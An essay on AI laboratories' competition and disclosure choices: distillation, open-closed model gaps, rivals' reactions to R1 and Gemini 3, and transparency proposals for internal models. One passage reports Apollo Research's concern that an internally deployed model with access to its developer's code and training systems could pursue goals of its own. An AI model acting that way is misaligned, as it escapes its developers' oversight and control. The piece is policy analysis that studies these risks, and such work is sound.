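A released model reveals more than a test score does. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle that has repeated since the early days of large language models. One laboratory deploys an advance, the others identify what is new, reverse-engineer it and build it into their own models, and the gap closes. Distillation speeds this up because anyone with access to a model can collect its answers and train their own model on them.

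*How far behind are open models?* compared models that outsiders can download with the best closed ones, and put the open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The difference may arise because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. A company that judges a rival by public scores may therefore think the race is closer than it is.

Models of research races assume that a disclosure has a fixed amount of spillover, but an AI company can choose how much its disclosures help rivals. A benchmark score gives them almost no technical help, a limited release to selected partners gives them a little, and a general release gives them a lot. A company that can do without the sales can therefore impress people with results from a model it keeps in-house, while helping its rivals very little.

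Rivals can learn that something is feasible from a score alone. Before 2024, nobody knew whether training a model to reason at length would work at large scale. Once o1 was out, every competitor knew it was worth trying. Choi's model would predict that such news encourages followers most where they were most doubtful. A rival learns only that it is behind when the news is an ordinary improvement on the last model that everybody expected.

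### How rivals reacted to R1 and Gemini 3

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described how it had trained it. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests and cost much less to use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new competitor invigorating and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but it had already promised that model for around the end of January, so the date is weak evidence of a change of plan. OpenAI made a clearer change soon afterwards, when it began to show users more of its models' reasoning, as DeepSeek did.

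*How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the release of R1. The gap has since widened. This is consistent with R1 having pushed the leading companies to move faster, but they also had far more computing power than DeepSeek and might have pulled ahead anyway.

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Within two weeks Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, which soon leaked. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and other products to focus on improving ChatGPT, and released GPT-5.2 on December 11. One of its executives said that the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date.

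OpenAI's first response was thus to move people from one project to another. The race models treat effort as a single quantity, so they leave out such shifts. A company might respond to a rival's success by shifting effort to its next model from its other products, or perhaps from its safety research, without spending more overall.

Both episodes look like an encouragement effect or a company defending its revenue, not like discouragement. But R1 and Gemini 3 were products that customers could switch to the same day, so the episodes are weak evidence of how a rival would react to news of a model that nobody can buy. The evidence is also biased, because a company that drops a project in response to a rival's lead may do so without announcing it.

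The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to a test of how disclosure affects competitors. The security company Palo Alto Networks first predicted that attackers would have comparable capabilities within about six months, and later said, according to The Decoder, that this assessment had "accelerated significantly". Any deterrent effect of the announcement was too small to stop others from closing in, but we can't tell from this whether the announcement sped them up.

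### Whether companies should show more

Few calls for more transparency are motivated by the race itself. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that AI companies will first use their most advanced future systems internally, which makes internal use a key source of both benefits and risks. They worry that a model with access to its developer's code and training systems could pursue goals of its own, and that a few insiders could gain great power from a system nobody else knows about.

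Kwon and Casper add that a company's use of its best models determines which products exist later, so a government that examines only released products does so too late. They compare AI with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

Charnock and colleagues favour disclosure but set out the main objections to it. A company that reports its safeguards in detail may show attackers how to get round them, and one that must publish what it finds may look less hard for problems. If a company reveals that it has moved a lot of computing power to internal research, its competitors may also feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues consider this last risk small if the public sees only summaries and trusted outsiders see the details.

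They also pick four items for companies to disclose first:

- which worrying behaviours they watch for in their models, and what they would do about them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews

Only the second of these reveals much to rivals about the state of the race. Requiring companies to publish the other three and report the second to a regulator would meet most of the safety concerns without revealing who is ahead. In the race models, whether to publish the second as well depends on what rivals would do with it.

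The main argument for publishing it, or at least for letting someone trustworthy confirm it, comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model of mutual restraint. In the earlier example, restraint could survive a delay of up to six months if the yearly hazard rate of disaster was 11%, and up to 13 months if it was 12%. Buck's 2.5 months would be short enough at either rate. OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months and o1 for ten before releasing them, which would be short enough only at 12%. The example's numbers are invented, but they suggest that the difference between today's delays and those of a few years ago could matter.

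Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, and the company expects that its published figures would change if developers agreed on a slower pace. It plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors, to verify its safety practices and monitor the figures. Fudenberg and Koh recommend much the same. This arrangement would work as a check on a slowdown only if the other companies adopted it too, and not all of Anthropic's rivals have published comparable figures.

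METR's pilot with four companies shows what voluntary arrangements can currently achieve. The companies gave METR access to internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and had no right to approve the final report. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could redact information about itself. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected what it pushed to publish.

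Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed radical transparency. Buck thinks the strongest versions of this proposal need more political will than exists today. He believes that he currently learns enough from outside the companies to make reasonable decisions. He is more worried about a future in which one company is well ahead and releases little, and its employees stop gossiping, because rivals and governments would then have the least information at the most important time.
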